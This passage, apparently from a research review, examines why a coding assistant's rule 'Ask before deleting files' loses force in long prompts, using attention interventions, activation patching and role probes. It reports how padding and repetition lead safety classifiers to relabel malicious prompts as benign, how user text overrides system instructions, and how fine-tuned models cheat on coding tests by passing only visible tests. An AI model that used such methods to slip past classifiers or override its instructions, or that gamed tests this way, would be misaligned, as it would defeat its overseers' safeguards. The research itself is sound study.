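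The random heads are also a weaker control than they seem, because they may start with much less attention on the unsafe text. Multiplying a head's attention to that text by eight and rescaling raises a 10% share to 47%, but a 0.1% share to only 0.8%. The selected heads may therefore have had more effect simply because more attention moved. A fairer control would move the same amount of attention in the random heads, or boost attention to a stretch of filler in the selected heads.

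Chen and colleagues got better results with a practical version of this intervention, which sharpened attention in selected heads without marking where the unsafe text was. On held-out examples from their benchmark, a combined score for detecting unsafe texts and avoiding false alarms rose from 64.9 to 76.4. Splitting each input into short pieces and flagging it if any piece looked unsafe raised the score to 82.0, but also increased false alarms from 17% to 29%.

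### Problems with repetition as a control

Repeating the unsafe text was meant to keep its proportion constant as the input grew, but repetition also changes what the input means. A page of only harmful requests is plainly harmful, while a single request amid thousands of words of encyclopedia text could be a quotation or an example. The harmless filler may therefore have both diluted the request and changed what kind of document the classifier inferred the input to be.

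There is some evidence that the meaning of the filler matters, not just the amount. Filler on the same topic as the unsafe text reduced detection less than random filler did, by an average of 1.7 to 4.5 points depending on length. If similar text were competing for attention, it should have reduced detection more. Chen and colleagues suggest that related filler keeps the subject of risk active in the model. The effect is small compared with the 51-point drop, so it doesn't overturn their account.

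Repetition can also cause errors. In *Overflip*, He, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that exact repetition alone made five of nine small safety classifiers relabel some malicious prompts as benign. Depending on the classifier, it changed the label of 8% to 92% of the prompts. In the classifier they examined closely, attention concentrated on a few positions within the repeated pattern instead of spreading out. He, Lin and colleagues suspect that the way many of these classifiers encode long distances makes the problem worse.

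The 18-point drop that Chen and colleagues found with repeated text may therefore come partly from repetition rather than length. Repetition could also have hidden some of the harm from length, because each copy gave the classifier another chance to detect the unsafe text. Subtracting one drop from the other therefore doesn't reliably measure dilution. The classifiers in *Overflip* had at most 596 million parameters, and many were designed for short inputs, so the larger ones in *LongGuard* may respond differently. Filling the input with many different unsafe texts would keep the proportion of unsafe text high without exact repetition.

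### What attention weights can show

An attention weight measures how strongly a head reads from a token, but not what it reads or what later layers do with it. Each token supplies a value vector $v_i$, and the head's output is

$$\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

A token with a large attention weight has little effect if its value vector is small or if later layers don't use it. Many heads also put much of their attention on "attention sinks", which are the first token or punctuation and carry little information about the prompt's content. Xiang found that sinks dominated attention in the fully trained Pythia model, so the amount of attention on the prompt poorly predicted how quickly the prompt's influence faded.

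Researchers disputed whether attention explains a model's behavior well before current chatbots existed. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) traces the dispute to 2019, when Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention patterns could produce the same predictions. That year, Serrano and Smith found that removing heavily attended tokens often changed little, while removing lightly attended ones sometimes caused severe failures. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that such results don't prove that attention has no explanatory role. Much of this work used older text-classification models. Many visualization tools still present attention as influence, an assumption that *LLMs Explain't* (2026) criticizes.

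Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, tested whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help text-generating models retain context. They raised attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%. Predictions did not improve in two models, seemed to get worse in a third, and in a fourth improved at short distances but worsened at long ones. The researchers concluded that average attention describes a model's computation but does not control it.

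That conclusion is too broad for this evidence. The models had at most 3.2 billion parameters, and Dangal and Shakya confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of five tokens. A comma is also very different from an instruction, so extra attention to it may add little information. They cite a retrieval test as further evidence, but its main comparison is evidence against the conclusion. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B had lost less of its attention than Llama-3.2-1B (82% against 90%) and ranked the right name first more often (84.0% against 58.5%). Their intervention does show that raising attention does not always change behavior.

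In a related case, *Attention Drift* (2026) reports that a drafter, a small model that speeds up a larger one by proposing its next few tokens, shifts its attention toward its own recent tokens as it writes. Correcting this shift alone did not improve performance, because the shift was a symptom of an underlying problem.

Averages over heads can mislead too. In *LongGuard*, the 5% of heads that attended most to the unsafe text supplied 28% to 52% of all the attention it received. Suppose only 10 of a model's 1,000 heads attend to the instruction about deleting files, and their attention to it falls from 60% to 10%. The average over all heads falls by only half a percentage point, although the model may have lost most of its access to the instruction. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) therefore treats heads separately when estimating which parts of a prompt influenced an answer,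 and describes removing text as the direct way to measure influence.

Adding up attention across layers is no more reliable. One such method, attention flow, follows every path by which information could pass from a token to the answer. *RIFT* (2026) reports that in Qwen3 models, attention flow ranked tokens by position, with the earliest highest, in 383 of 384 prompts. By that measure, an instruction at the top of a prompt would seem influential regardless of its actual effect. A score based on the single easiest path predicted the tokens' actual effects far better, so attention weights can be useful when researchers combine them in the right way.

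Instructions can also affect a model indirectly. Later tokens attend to the instruction and carry some of its content forward, so when the model chooses whether to delete a file, it may get the rule from those tokens rather than from the instruction itself. Low attention to the instruction at that point doesn't prove that the instruction has lost its influence.

Finally, role inference can itself lower attention to an instruction. A head scores earlier tokens against a query, a vector that reflects how previous layers have represented the context. Once the model has inferred that it is an autonomous release engineer, its heads may score "Ask before deleting files" as less relevant to a routine cleanup. The drop in attention would then mediate the inferred role's effect on behavior.

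Comparing how much attention a head gives to two passages can help tell context dilution apart from role inference. Under the softmax formula, the ratio between the two amounts depends only on the passages' own scores, so added text can't change it just by taking attention. Suppose the instruction and a neighboring passage each receive 20% of a head's attention in the short prompt. If each receives 5% in the long prompt, the new text has taken attention from both equally. If the instruction receives 2% and its neighbor 8%, the head now scores the instruction lower relative to its neighbor. Dilution within that head then can't be the whole explanation, though this doesn't prove that the model inferred a role.

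### What would count as causal evidence

To show that lost attention caused a change in behavior, an experimenter has to restore the attention and see whether the behavior returns. For the coding assistant, this means raising the share of attention each head gives the instruction in the long prompt to its level in the short one. The share should go no higher, because Guardieiro and colleagues' results show that extra attention can increase compliance whatever the original problem was. The reverse test lowers each head's share in the short prompt to its level in the long one. If dilution is the cause, the assistant should then ask roughly as rarely as it does with the long prompt.

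As controls for both tests, the experimenter should move the same amount of attention in random heads, and should also boost attention to an irrelevant passage in the heads that attend to the instruction. The experimenter should also measure attention to the description of the engineer, because any attention the instruction gains must come from other text. If attention to the description drops a lot, the intervention may have weakened the role cues.

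If the assistant still rarely asks after its attention to the instruction is back to normal, dilution of that attention is unlikely to be the cause. If it starts asking again, the cause is less clear, because an inferred role could have lowered the attention in the first place. To help separate the two explanations, the experimenter can add enough neutral filler to the short prompt to reduce attention to the instruction by the same amount, in the same heads, as the engineer's description does. If the assistant keeps asking with the filler but not with the description, the loss of attention can't be the whole explanation.

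## Activation patching between prompts

Restoring attention to an instruction tests only one possible mediator. With activation patching, researchers can search the whole model for activations that mediate a change in behavior. The conclusions they can draw about context dilution and role inference depend on which activations they copy and how the two prompts differ.

### The procedure

Patching takes three runs of the model (Zhang and Nanda, 2023, *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*). Suppose the coding assistant is given one of two prompts, each 6,000 tokens long and containing "Ask before deleting files." The assistant asks when the prompt describes an engineer who is proud of never having to undo a release, but deletes without asking when the engineer is proud of never delaying one.

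1. *Clean run.* The researcher runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations.
2. *Altered run.* The researcher runs the model on the second prompt and records the output.
3. *Patched run.* The researcher runs the second prompt again, but replaces one chosen activation with the one saved from the clean run.

To measure the outcome, suppose the model's next token is either "Should", which begins a question, or "Deleting", which begins a report of what it is doing. A logit is the score a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. The logit difference (LD) is the logit of "Should" minus the logit of "Deleting", so a positive value favors asking. The normalized effect of a patch is

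$$\text{effect} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{altered}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{altered}}}$$

If the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −2 in the altered run and 0 in the patched run, the effect is 2/5, or 40%. If these two tokens were the only options, the probability of asking would be 95% in the clean run, 12% in the altered run and 50% in the patched run.

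A single patch tests one place in the network, so researchers usually repeat the procedure across many layers, token positions and pairs of prompts (*PatchLens*, 2026). *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), which applies patching to negative instructions, adds a simple software check. A patched run that replaces nothing should reproduce the original output exactly.

### Patching in and patching out

The three runs above test whether clean activations are sufficient to restore the behavior when patched into the altered run. A researcher can also copy altered activations into the clean run to test whether the activations they replace are necessary for the behavior. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) calls the first method denoising and the second noising, and stresses that the two are not symmetric.

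The difference matters when a prompt causes both dilution and a change of role. Suppose the assistant asks only if both the instruction has enough influence and the inferred role is careful. Patching in only one of them doesn't restore the asking, because the other is still missing, but patching out either one stops it. If either one is enough, patching in either restores the asking, but patching out only one has no effect because the other remains. A researcher who patches in only one direction could therefore wrongly conclude that neither cause matters.

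If copying a late-layer activation from the clean run restores the behavior, the relevant information passes through that point, but it may have arisen much earlier. An activation from layer 20, for example, already reflects everything that the first 19 layers did with the clean prompt.

### Choosing what to copy

A token's residual vector contains everything earlier layers have written to it, while an attention head's output contains only what that head adds to the token. An attention pattern contains only the head's attention weights, without the content they apply to.

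| Copied from the clean run | Left as in the altered run | What the patch tests |
|---|---|---|
| Attention patterns | The content of every token | Dilution |
| The content of the role description's tokens | Attention patterns | Role inference |
| A head's whole output | The other heads | Either cause, without separating them |
| The last token's residual vector | Every other token's vector | Either cause, without separating them |

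For example, suppose a head divides its attention between the instruction and the description of the engineer. Each unit of attention on the instruction adds 4 to the logit difference. Each unit on the description adds 1 if the engineer is careful and subtracts 1 if the engineer is hurried. In the clean run, the instruction gets 60% of the attention and the head contributes $0.6 \times 4 + 0.4 \times 1 = 2.8$. In the altered run, the instruction gets 20% and the head contributes $0.2 \times 4 - 0.8 \times 1 = 0$.

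Copying only the clean attention pattern gives $0.6 \times 4 - 0.4 \times 1 = 2.0$, an effect of 71%. Copying only the clean content gives $0.2 \times 4 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.6$, an effect of 57%. These add up to more than 100% because the causes interact. A hurried description does less harm when it gets less attention. The percentages are therefore not each cause's share of the total effect. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) cites work by Vaidyanathan and colleagues showing that patching estimates contain interaction effects, which grow with the distance between the clean and patched activations.

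To check whether the inferred role lowered attention to the instruction, the researcher can copy the careful description's content twice, once holding the altered attention patterns fixed and once letting the model recompute them. If the assistant starts asking only when the patterns are recomputed, the role affected the behavior by changing where the model attends. *Path patching*, which lets a patch affect only one chosen later component, can trace this effect in more detail.

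Patching the instruction's activations would change nothing in this example. The instruction comes before the description, and a token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones, so the instruction's activations are identical in both runs.

### Prompts of unequal length

In the original case, the company's prompt grew from a few hundred tokens to 6,000. Most of the tokens in the long prompt have no counterpart in the short one, and an attention pattern with 300 weights can't simply replace one with 6,000.

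One remedy is to make the prompts equally long. Zhang and Nanda recommend replacing the key words with similar ones that take up the same number of tokens, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". But patching traces only what differs between the prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" finds the parts of the model that handle the person, but not those that establish that the answer is a country. Similarly, patching between two 6,000-token prompts can't reveal an effect of length that both share. A test of dilution needs prompts of equal length that draw different amounts of attention away from the instruction, without either implying a role.

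The other remedy is to patch only the last token, which exists in a prompt of any length. The model predicts its next token from this position, so the patch often has a strong effect. But it is nearly useless for separating the two explanations, because by the later layers the last token's vector combines information from the whole prompt, including both the instruction's influence and any inferred role. Copying it could restore the asking whichever of the two had changed.

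### Identities that differ by one word

In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) used prompts that differed by a single token. A system prompt told the model it was, for example, "a good student" or "a bad student", and the model then answered about 14,000 MMLU questions. They tested 16 one-word identities based on race, color, praise or criticism, along with the usual "helpful assistant". Most of the results come from the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2.

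The identities had little effect on overall accuracy. There were 272 questions that the model got right as a good student and wrong as a bad one, and 245 for which the reverse was true. For patching, Poonia and Jain chose ten pairs of identities and kept only the questions that the first identity got right and the second got wrong. They then copied activations from the first run into the second. Their score was the rise in the correct answer's logit minus the average rise across all four answers:

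$$\Delta_r = \left[l_{\text{correct}}^{\text{patched}} - l_{\text{correct}}^{\text{altered}}\right] - \left[\bar{l}^{\text{ patched}} - \bar{l}^{\text{ altered}}\right]$$

If the correct answer's logit rises by 0.5 and the average by 0.2, the score is 0.3. Unlike the normalized effect, this score doesn't show what fraction of the original difference the patch restored.

Two parts of the network mattered across all ten pairs: layers 1–3 of the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each token separately, and attention layers 9–11. In the first MLP layer, patching only the identity word worked nearly as well as patching every token, but in later MLP layers, patching that word alone had little effect. The early MLP layers had no direct effect on the answer. When Poonia and Jain changed only what a layer added directly to the final prediction, leaving the layers in between as they were,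 only the last few MLP layers mattered.

They conclude that early MLP layers turn the identity word into a richer representation, which the middle attention layers then use to shape the answer. In support, they report that copying MLP activations from the "good" run into the "Asian" run made attention heads that had focused on the racial identity attend to it much less. Changing the content of a role token can therefore change where a model attends, even when prompt length stays the same. But these heads were attending to the identity word itself, so the result doesn't show that a role can draw attention away from a separate instruction.

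The volume of text can't explain the differences between identities, and the prompt contains no instruction that "good" or "bad" would contradict. The location of the effect is weaker evidence, because when two prompts differ in one word, the difference has to enter the network at that word. Zhang and Nanda also point out that the first MLP layer of GPT-2 strongly affects its output on any task, and the same may be true of Llama. The comparison between "good" and "sharp" is stronger evidence. The two words mean nearly the same thing here, and patching between them had noticeably less effect in all three models that Poonia and Jain tested.

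They are less convincing when they claim that patching from the helpful assistant into a racial identity improved the answers by removing a bias that had hampered the model's reasoning. They had selected questions that the assistant got right and the other identity got wrong, so a patch toward the assistant was almost bound to help. With "Asian student", 262 questions fit that description, while on 227 the student was right and the assistant was wrong.

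### Hints about the user

A model may also infer a user's characteristics. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, studied whether hints about a user's race, gender or age change the movies a model recommends. They generated 50 sets of five-turn conversations. In one version, each user message contained a hint, such as a mention of a Kwanzaa celebration or the slang "no cap". A matched version covered the same topics with neutral details. Both versions ended with the same request for five movies.

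Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters. Hints that the user was White had no significant effect on any of them.

Since the hints could change the number of tokens, Yan and colleagues patched only the last token. At each layer, they copied its residual vector from the conversation with hints into the neutral one. Many different titles could begin the answer, so they compared the model's probabilities for every possible next token instead of using a logit difference. Their measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The effect of a patch was

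$$\text{effect} = 1 - \frac{\text{JSD}(p_{\text{patched}},\, p_{\text{hints}})}{\text{JSD}(p_{\text{neutral}},\, p_{\text{hints}}) + 0.005}$$

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off at those limits. If the neutral and hinted conversations start 0.40 apart and the patch reduces the gap to 0.10, the effect is about 75%. For each kind of hint, they dropped the 40% of conversations with the smallest gaps, where there was little to restore, and ranked the layers by their average effect.

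This ranking can't show where the model first reacted to the hints. After the last attention layer, no more information moves between tokens, so copying the last token's vector there reproduces the hinted prediction in full. Later layers therefore tend to score well whatever caused the difference.

The ranking was useful for choosing where to measure. In the ten highest-ranked layers, a larger difference between the two last-token vectors predicted a larger change in the recommendations. The correlation reached 0.87 for hints of an Asian user in Llama-3-8B and was much weaker for hints of a White user, which barely changed the recommendations.

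Yan and colleagues then averaged these differences into a direction for each attribute and removed it while the model ran, which is a form of steering. In Mistral-7B, removing the gender direction from conversations with hints of both race and gender lowered the share of gender-stereotyped movies by 17 percentage points, while the share of race-stereotyped movies changed by less than half a point. The effect was less selective in Qwen3-8B, where removing the race direction from conversations with hints of race and age lowered the share of race-stereotyped movies by 13 points and the share of age-stereotyped movies by 10.

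These results show that the hints leave an internal trace that affects the answer, but not that the model infers who the user is, and Yan and colleagues don't claim it does. A conversation about Kwanzaa makes films about Black culture a more natural continuation, even if the model draws no conclusion about the user. The release engineer's description raises the same problem, because pages about clearing out old builds could make deletion more likely by association alone, without dilution or role inference. The rival descriptions in a patching experiment should therefore mention deletion equally often.

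### Undoing a trained behavior

Copying activations between two versions of a model, rather than between two prompts, avoids the problem of length. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B to mention goblins, reason briefly, agree with users' wrong answers, or cheat on coding tasks by writing code that passes only the visible tests. Each of the 120 models learned one behavior under one of 15 system prompts. Some behaviors appeared under almost any prompt, while others appeared mostly under the training prompt.

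Zhao and colleagues propose that every model has a default persona that influences its behavior in all contexts, alongside local personas tied to particular prompts. If so, behavior learned in training should spread widely when the training system prompt brings out a persona close to the default. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each system prompt moved the model's average activations from those with no system prompt. Behavior learned under prompts that moved the activations further tended to stay more closely tied to those prompts, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama.

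To find which activations carried the learned behaviors, researchers gave the fine-tuned model and the original the same text, then replaced the fine-tuned model's residual stream at one layer with the original's. In a Qwen model trained to cheat under the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", patching layer 16 at the tags that open the assistant's reply lowered cheating from 72% to 46%. Patching the middle layers, roughly 11 to 19 of 36, had the largest effects, while patching earlier or later layers left the behavior intact.

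Behaviors that stayed tied to their training prompt relied more on activations at the system prompt, while behaviors that had spread widely relied more on activations at the reply tags. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the reply tags may carry the default persona and the system prompt a local one. But the reply tags come at the end of the input, so their activations can contain information from all of it. Patching them, like patching the last token, can't show whether the model lost a persona, a rule or a habit.

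A second experiment supports the persona account more directly. Zhao and colleagues first trained the model to respond to ordinary web text under a "playful mentor" prompt as it would with no system prompt, then taught it to cheat under the mentor prompt. The first step eliminated the gap in cheating between the mentor prompt and other prompts, which was 18.5 percentage points without it. Training the mentor to respond like one of three other characters also narrowed the gap, to between 7 and 12 points, so the effect was not unique to the model's default behavior. Aligning two characters unrelated to the mentor did not narrow it.

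All of this concerns how training changes a model, but in the coding assistant's case only the prompt changed. One of Zhao and colleagues' preliminary tests is closer to that case. They fine-tuned Qwen to accept harmful requests, then gave it a four-sentence system prompt telling it to refuse them. The fine-tuned model still accepted 26% of the requests, while the original model accepted none under the same prompt. An instruction can therefore fail because of a model's trained defaults, even when there is almost no other text to dilute it.

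### When patches mislead

A patch can have little effect because another part of the model compensates. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which take over when a researcher disrupts the heads that normally perform a task. In one study they cite, the backup compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. If a head that attends to the instruction normally adds 2 to the logit difference, patching it out might then lower the difference by only 0.6. Patching several heads at once can reveal more of the effect.

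The outcome measure can also distort the result. Adding 2 to the logit difference raises the probability of asking from 12% to 50% if the difference starts at −2, but only from 0.2% to 1.8% if it starts at −6. Zhang and Nanda found that measuring probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. In one of their tests, the right answer had an average probability of just 3% in the altered run, so a harmful component could barely lower it further. They found only one of two such heads using probability, but found both using the logit difference.

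Logit differences can also make damage look like restored behavior. A patch that only damages the coding assistant could make "Should" and "Deleting" equally unlikely. The logit difference would then rise from −2 to 0, and the formula would give a restoration of 40%. Checking each logit separately and reading the patched model's output would expose the mistake.

A control patch that changes little makes a result look more specific than it is. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) tests whether the layers that a system prompt changes most cause its effect on coding answers. It replaces the activations in the five most-changed layers with those from a run without the prompt, then does the same for the five least-changed layers as a control. The activations in the least-changed layers are nearly the same in both runs, so the control patch changes far less than the main patch. The random heads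 in *LongGuard* may have had the same problem. Activations from an unrelated prompt could provide a fairer control.

Which parts of the network patching identifies depends on how the prompt was altered. Zhang and Nanda used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Three heads in GPT-2 are known to copy the answer. When the altered sentence changed only the second "John", patching found at most one of them. When it changed the earlier names instead, almost every version of the method found all three. For the coding assistant, patching between prompts that differ in the engineer's character may reveal nothing about how the model handles the instruction. Changing the instruction may likewise miss how it handles the role.

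The most disputed problem arises when researchers patch only one direction within an activation. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) illustrates it with a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. The network's three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output, and the second is always zero.

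Suppose a researcher patches from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units. The hidden units change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch uses a difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to switch on the second unit, which is normally inactive. The result could be mistaken for evidence that the network stores its input along this direction.

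Makelov and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-2 Small on the same task of naming who receives something. Patching a whole MLP layer strengthened the model's preference for the right name by 8%, but patching one direction within that layer weakened it by 47%. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the output, the weakening fell to 13%. The same removal only reduced the effect of a direction in the residual stream from 141% to 128%. Makelov and colleagues argue that patches in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion.

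Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They note that patches in MLP layers changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, and they interpret this as a failure to find anything. They also show that the check can reject a correct explanation. In the tiny network, the third unit carries the input, but after the same removal, patching it from 1 to 5 produces an output of only 1.8.

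*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) supports a broader version of the concern. It reports that many kinds of intervention often put a model into states outside its natural range, where they can activate hidden circuits. A successful patch therefore needs further support, although not every such patch is misleading. If patching a "careful engineer" direction makes the coding assistant ask again, the researcher should also patch the whole residual vector at the same place. If the direction works and the whole vector doesn't, patching the direction may have made the model ask through a pathway it doesn't normally use.

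## Probes for whose text the model thinks it is reading

Activation patching can locate the activations that carry a change in behavior, but it doesn't reveal what they represent. A role probe uses those activations to detect whether the model treats a token as system text, user text, tool output, the assistant's private reasoning or the assistant's reply. Under dilution, a model could still treat "Ask before deleting files" as system text but attend to it less. Under role inference, it might stop treating the sentence as system text, and the sentence would lose the priority its tag was meant to give it.

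### How to train a role probe

In ordinary conversations, tag and style go together. User text has user tags and tends to consist of questions, while reasoning has reasoning tags and reads like working notes. A classifier trained on these conversations, with each token's tag as its label, could succeed just by recognizing questions, and it couldn't show whether the model itself relies on the tag or the style.

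Ye and colleagues therefore used text with no natural role. For each model, they took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from web pages and other pre-training text, and made five copies of each, one inside each role's tags. The copies contain the same words, so a probe can distinguish them only by the effect of the tags.

Ye and colleagues also controlled for position. In many models the assistant's reply follows a block of reasoning, so its tokens come later in the input than those of other roles. They filled that block with random text of varying length and put matching filler at the start of the other copies of the passage. They then discarded the activations from the filler and tags and kept those from the passage.

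They then trained one probe per layer. For a token with activations $h$, the probability of role $r$ is

$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{e^{w_r \cdot h + b_r}}{\sum_{r'} e^{w_{r'} \cdot h + b_{r'}}}$$

where training sets a list of weights $w_r$ and a constant $b_r$ for each role. A passage's *system score* or *user score* is the average of this probability over its tokens.

Ye and colleagues accepted a probe only if it accurately classified new neutral passages and identified the roles in real conversations, which it had not been trained on. In a conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI, the reasoning score averaged 85% on the model's reasoning, 3% on the user's messages and 5% on the replies. The method requires a model that separates roles along straight directions in activation space. Ye and colleagues found this separation for user and assistant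 text in every model they tested, but less often for reasoning, and gpt-oss-20b separated all the roles unusually well.

### Style against tags

When Ye and colleagues removed every tag from the tomato conversation, the model's reasoning still scored 83% as reasoning, down from 85%, even though the probe had learned only the effect of tags. When they put the whole conversation in user tags, the reasoning scored 85% as reasoning and 2% as user text.

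They repeated the test on 200 conversations with real users, this time putting everything in tool tags.

| Model | User score of users' messages, in user tags | User score of the same messages, in tool tags |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% |

The tool score of these messages never exceeded 20%. The wrong tag had even less effect on text in the assistant's style, which kept an assistant score of 85% to 98%.

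Style had a larger effect on the user score than the tags did in all four models, but the tags still had some effect. Changing the tag lowered the score by roughly 4 in log odds in gpt-oss-20b, enough to take an ambiguous passage from 50% to about 2%. In the other three models, it lowered the score by only 0.3 to 0.7.

Ye and colleagues conclude that a tag and a matching style activate the same internal feature. But training the probes on neutral text can't fully establish what that feature is. A user tag probably leads a model to expect questions and requests, and a probe that picked up this expectation would respond to anything that looks like a question, so it would be measuring style rather than perceived role. Ye and colleagues mainly used the probes to study attacks on chat assistants and agents. Attacks were more successful when scores for the wrong role were higher, so the scores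 do at least track something relevant to behavior.

A probe could test whether the coding assistant treats the first-person work log in its prompt as its own record. A high score for the assistant or reasoning role on the log would suggest that it does.

### System text away from the start

For system text, position matters more than the tag, at least in gpt-oss-20b. Ye and colleagues removed the tags from 200 conversations, shuffled the turns, and inserted the model's standard system prompt, correctly tagged, at token 100. The prompt's system score averaged 5%, about the same as the untagged text just before it. Untagged text at the start scored close to 100%, and the score fell almost steadily from there.

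The probe can't have learned from its own training data to associate early positions with system text, because every role occupied the same positions there. The association more likely comes from the model's training, in which system text nearly always comes first. The size of the effect is less certain, because the probe wasn't trained on untagged text at the start of an input and may have extrapolated badly.

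This offers a semantic explanation for why system prompts lose priority as they get longer, which researchers usually attribute to attention decay. The model may no longer treat the later parts of a long system prompt as system text, in which case the rules near the end should be the weakest. The preference for recent text that *HELMET* found in retrieval would instead favor those rules, so testing one rule at different positions in a long system prompt would help to tell the two explanations apart.

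However, it doesn't explain the coding assistant's behavior. "Ask before deleting files" comes before the description of the release engineer, so, as in the patching example, the description can't change the instruction's activations or lower its system score. If the company had put the description first, the score could well have dropped.

### Adding text before or after an instruction

Wang, Jiang and colleagues had already found behavioral signs of this in *The Illusion of Role Separation* (2025). They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B to treat system text as instructions and user text purely as data. In one training example, the system text asks whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user text is "What if humans could live forever?" The correct response is "Hypothetical" rather than an answer to the user's question.

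Wang and colleagues found that their model used two shortcuts when it appeared to distinguish system text from user text. When they swapped the two texts, the responses hardly changed, so the model was identifying instructions by the type of task rather than by the tag. Adding swapped examples to the training data helped, but they then found that the model also gave special status to whatever was closest to the start of the input.

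Adding general sentences, such as "Safeguard truth and accuracy", before the main instruction in the system text made the model far more likely to obey the user text instead. Adding them after the instruction did much less harm. In a simplified task, where the system text asked for a yes-or-no check and the user text asked for a different word, the first insertion cut accuracy from 100% to below 50%.

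If dilution worked through volume, the sentences should do about equal harm in either place. If it worked through distance, they should do more harm after the instruction, because they push the instruction further from the answer only when they come after it. The model instead behaved as if the first sentences were the system's instructions and everything after them, including the real instruction, had the same rank as the user's text.

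General sentences have meaning of their own, so Wang and colleagues also varied distance alone. In one test they inserted blank tokens before the instruction. In another they only raised the instruction's position numbers, as if there were text in front of it. Both changes gradually weakened the instruction. Dilution by volume can't explain the second result, since there were no new tokens to take attention. But the instruction may still have lost attention, because the shift also changes attention scores and creates the kind of unfamiliar gap that hurt retrieval in Liu's experiments.

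The shortcut came at least partly from the training data, where the main instruction always opened the system text. Adding examples with other text before that instruction reduced the problem. Fine-tuning with a fixed gap of 256 or 512 position numbers between system and user text also helped, because the gap marks each token more clearly as system or user text. Similar results in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model suggest the shortcut is easy to learn, but they don't show that every commercial model has it.

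### Predicting which instruction wins

Ye and colleagues also compared a role-based and a length-based predictor on the same failures, using 160 prompts whose system and user instructions contradict each other. *Who is In Charge?* (Zeng, 2025) quotes a conflict from the same source. The system text requires at least ten sentences, but the user, who asks why *Star Wars* is so popular, wants fewer than five.

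They recorded gpt-oss-20b's activations before it began to answer, and used the ratio of its system score to its user score to predict whether the user's instruction would win. For comparison, they also predicted this from the number of tokens, the average size of the activations, and from shuffled labels, which should carry no information.

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ratio of system score to user score | 0.74 |
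| Average size of the activations | 0.60 |
| Number of tokens | 0.59 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.52 |

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a predictor ranks cases. Here it is the probability that the predictor gives a higher chance of a user win to a randomly chosen conflict that the user's instruction won than to a randomly chosen one that the system's instruction won. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If each side had won 80 of the 160 conflicts, there would be 6,400 such pairs, and an AUC of 0.74 would mean that the predictor ranked about 4,740 of them correctly, not that 74% of its predictions were right.

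With so few conflicts, the margin of error is around 0.08 either way even if wins were evenly split. The role ratio's lead over token count is probably real, but it is weak evidence against dilution. Prompts like the one about *Star Wars* are only a few dozen words long, so they contain hardly any surplus text to dilute the instruction. Token count is also a poor measure of dilution in general. In Liu's retrieval experiments, attention share predicted losses far better than prompt length did. A fair test would have compared the role ratio with the instruction's attention share, which Ye and colleagues did not include.

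There is some evidence for that rival explanation. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, studied conflicts from the same source in Llama and Qwen models. In a representative failure, most of the attention went to the user's instruction. Compliance with the system's instruction rose from under 18% to as much as 92% when they enlarged its value vectors and shrank those of the user's instruction. But amplifying an instruction, like boosting attention to it, can work regardless of why the model failed to follow it.

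The content of the instructions is another possible explanation, because models obey some kinds of instruction more readily than others. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tried to predict which instruction gpt-oss-20b would follow in 41 kinds of conflict. A classifier given only the conflicting instructions, their phrasing and which side gave each one was right 77% of the time, averaged over the two outcomes. A probe trained on activations to make the same prediction reached 93%. The 160 conflicts have no similar baseline, so some of the role ratio's success could come from the instructions' content rather than from whose they appear to be.

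### From prediction to cause

Position alone could also produce the correlation. Early text has a high system score, and the first tokens of an input tend to receive a lot of attention. An early instruction might therefore be both more system-like and followed more reliably, without the first causing the second. The inferred role could also affect attention, if a model attends more to text that it treats as the system's.

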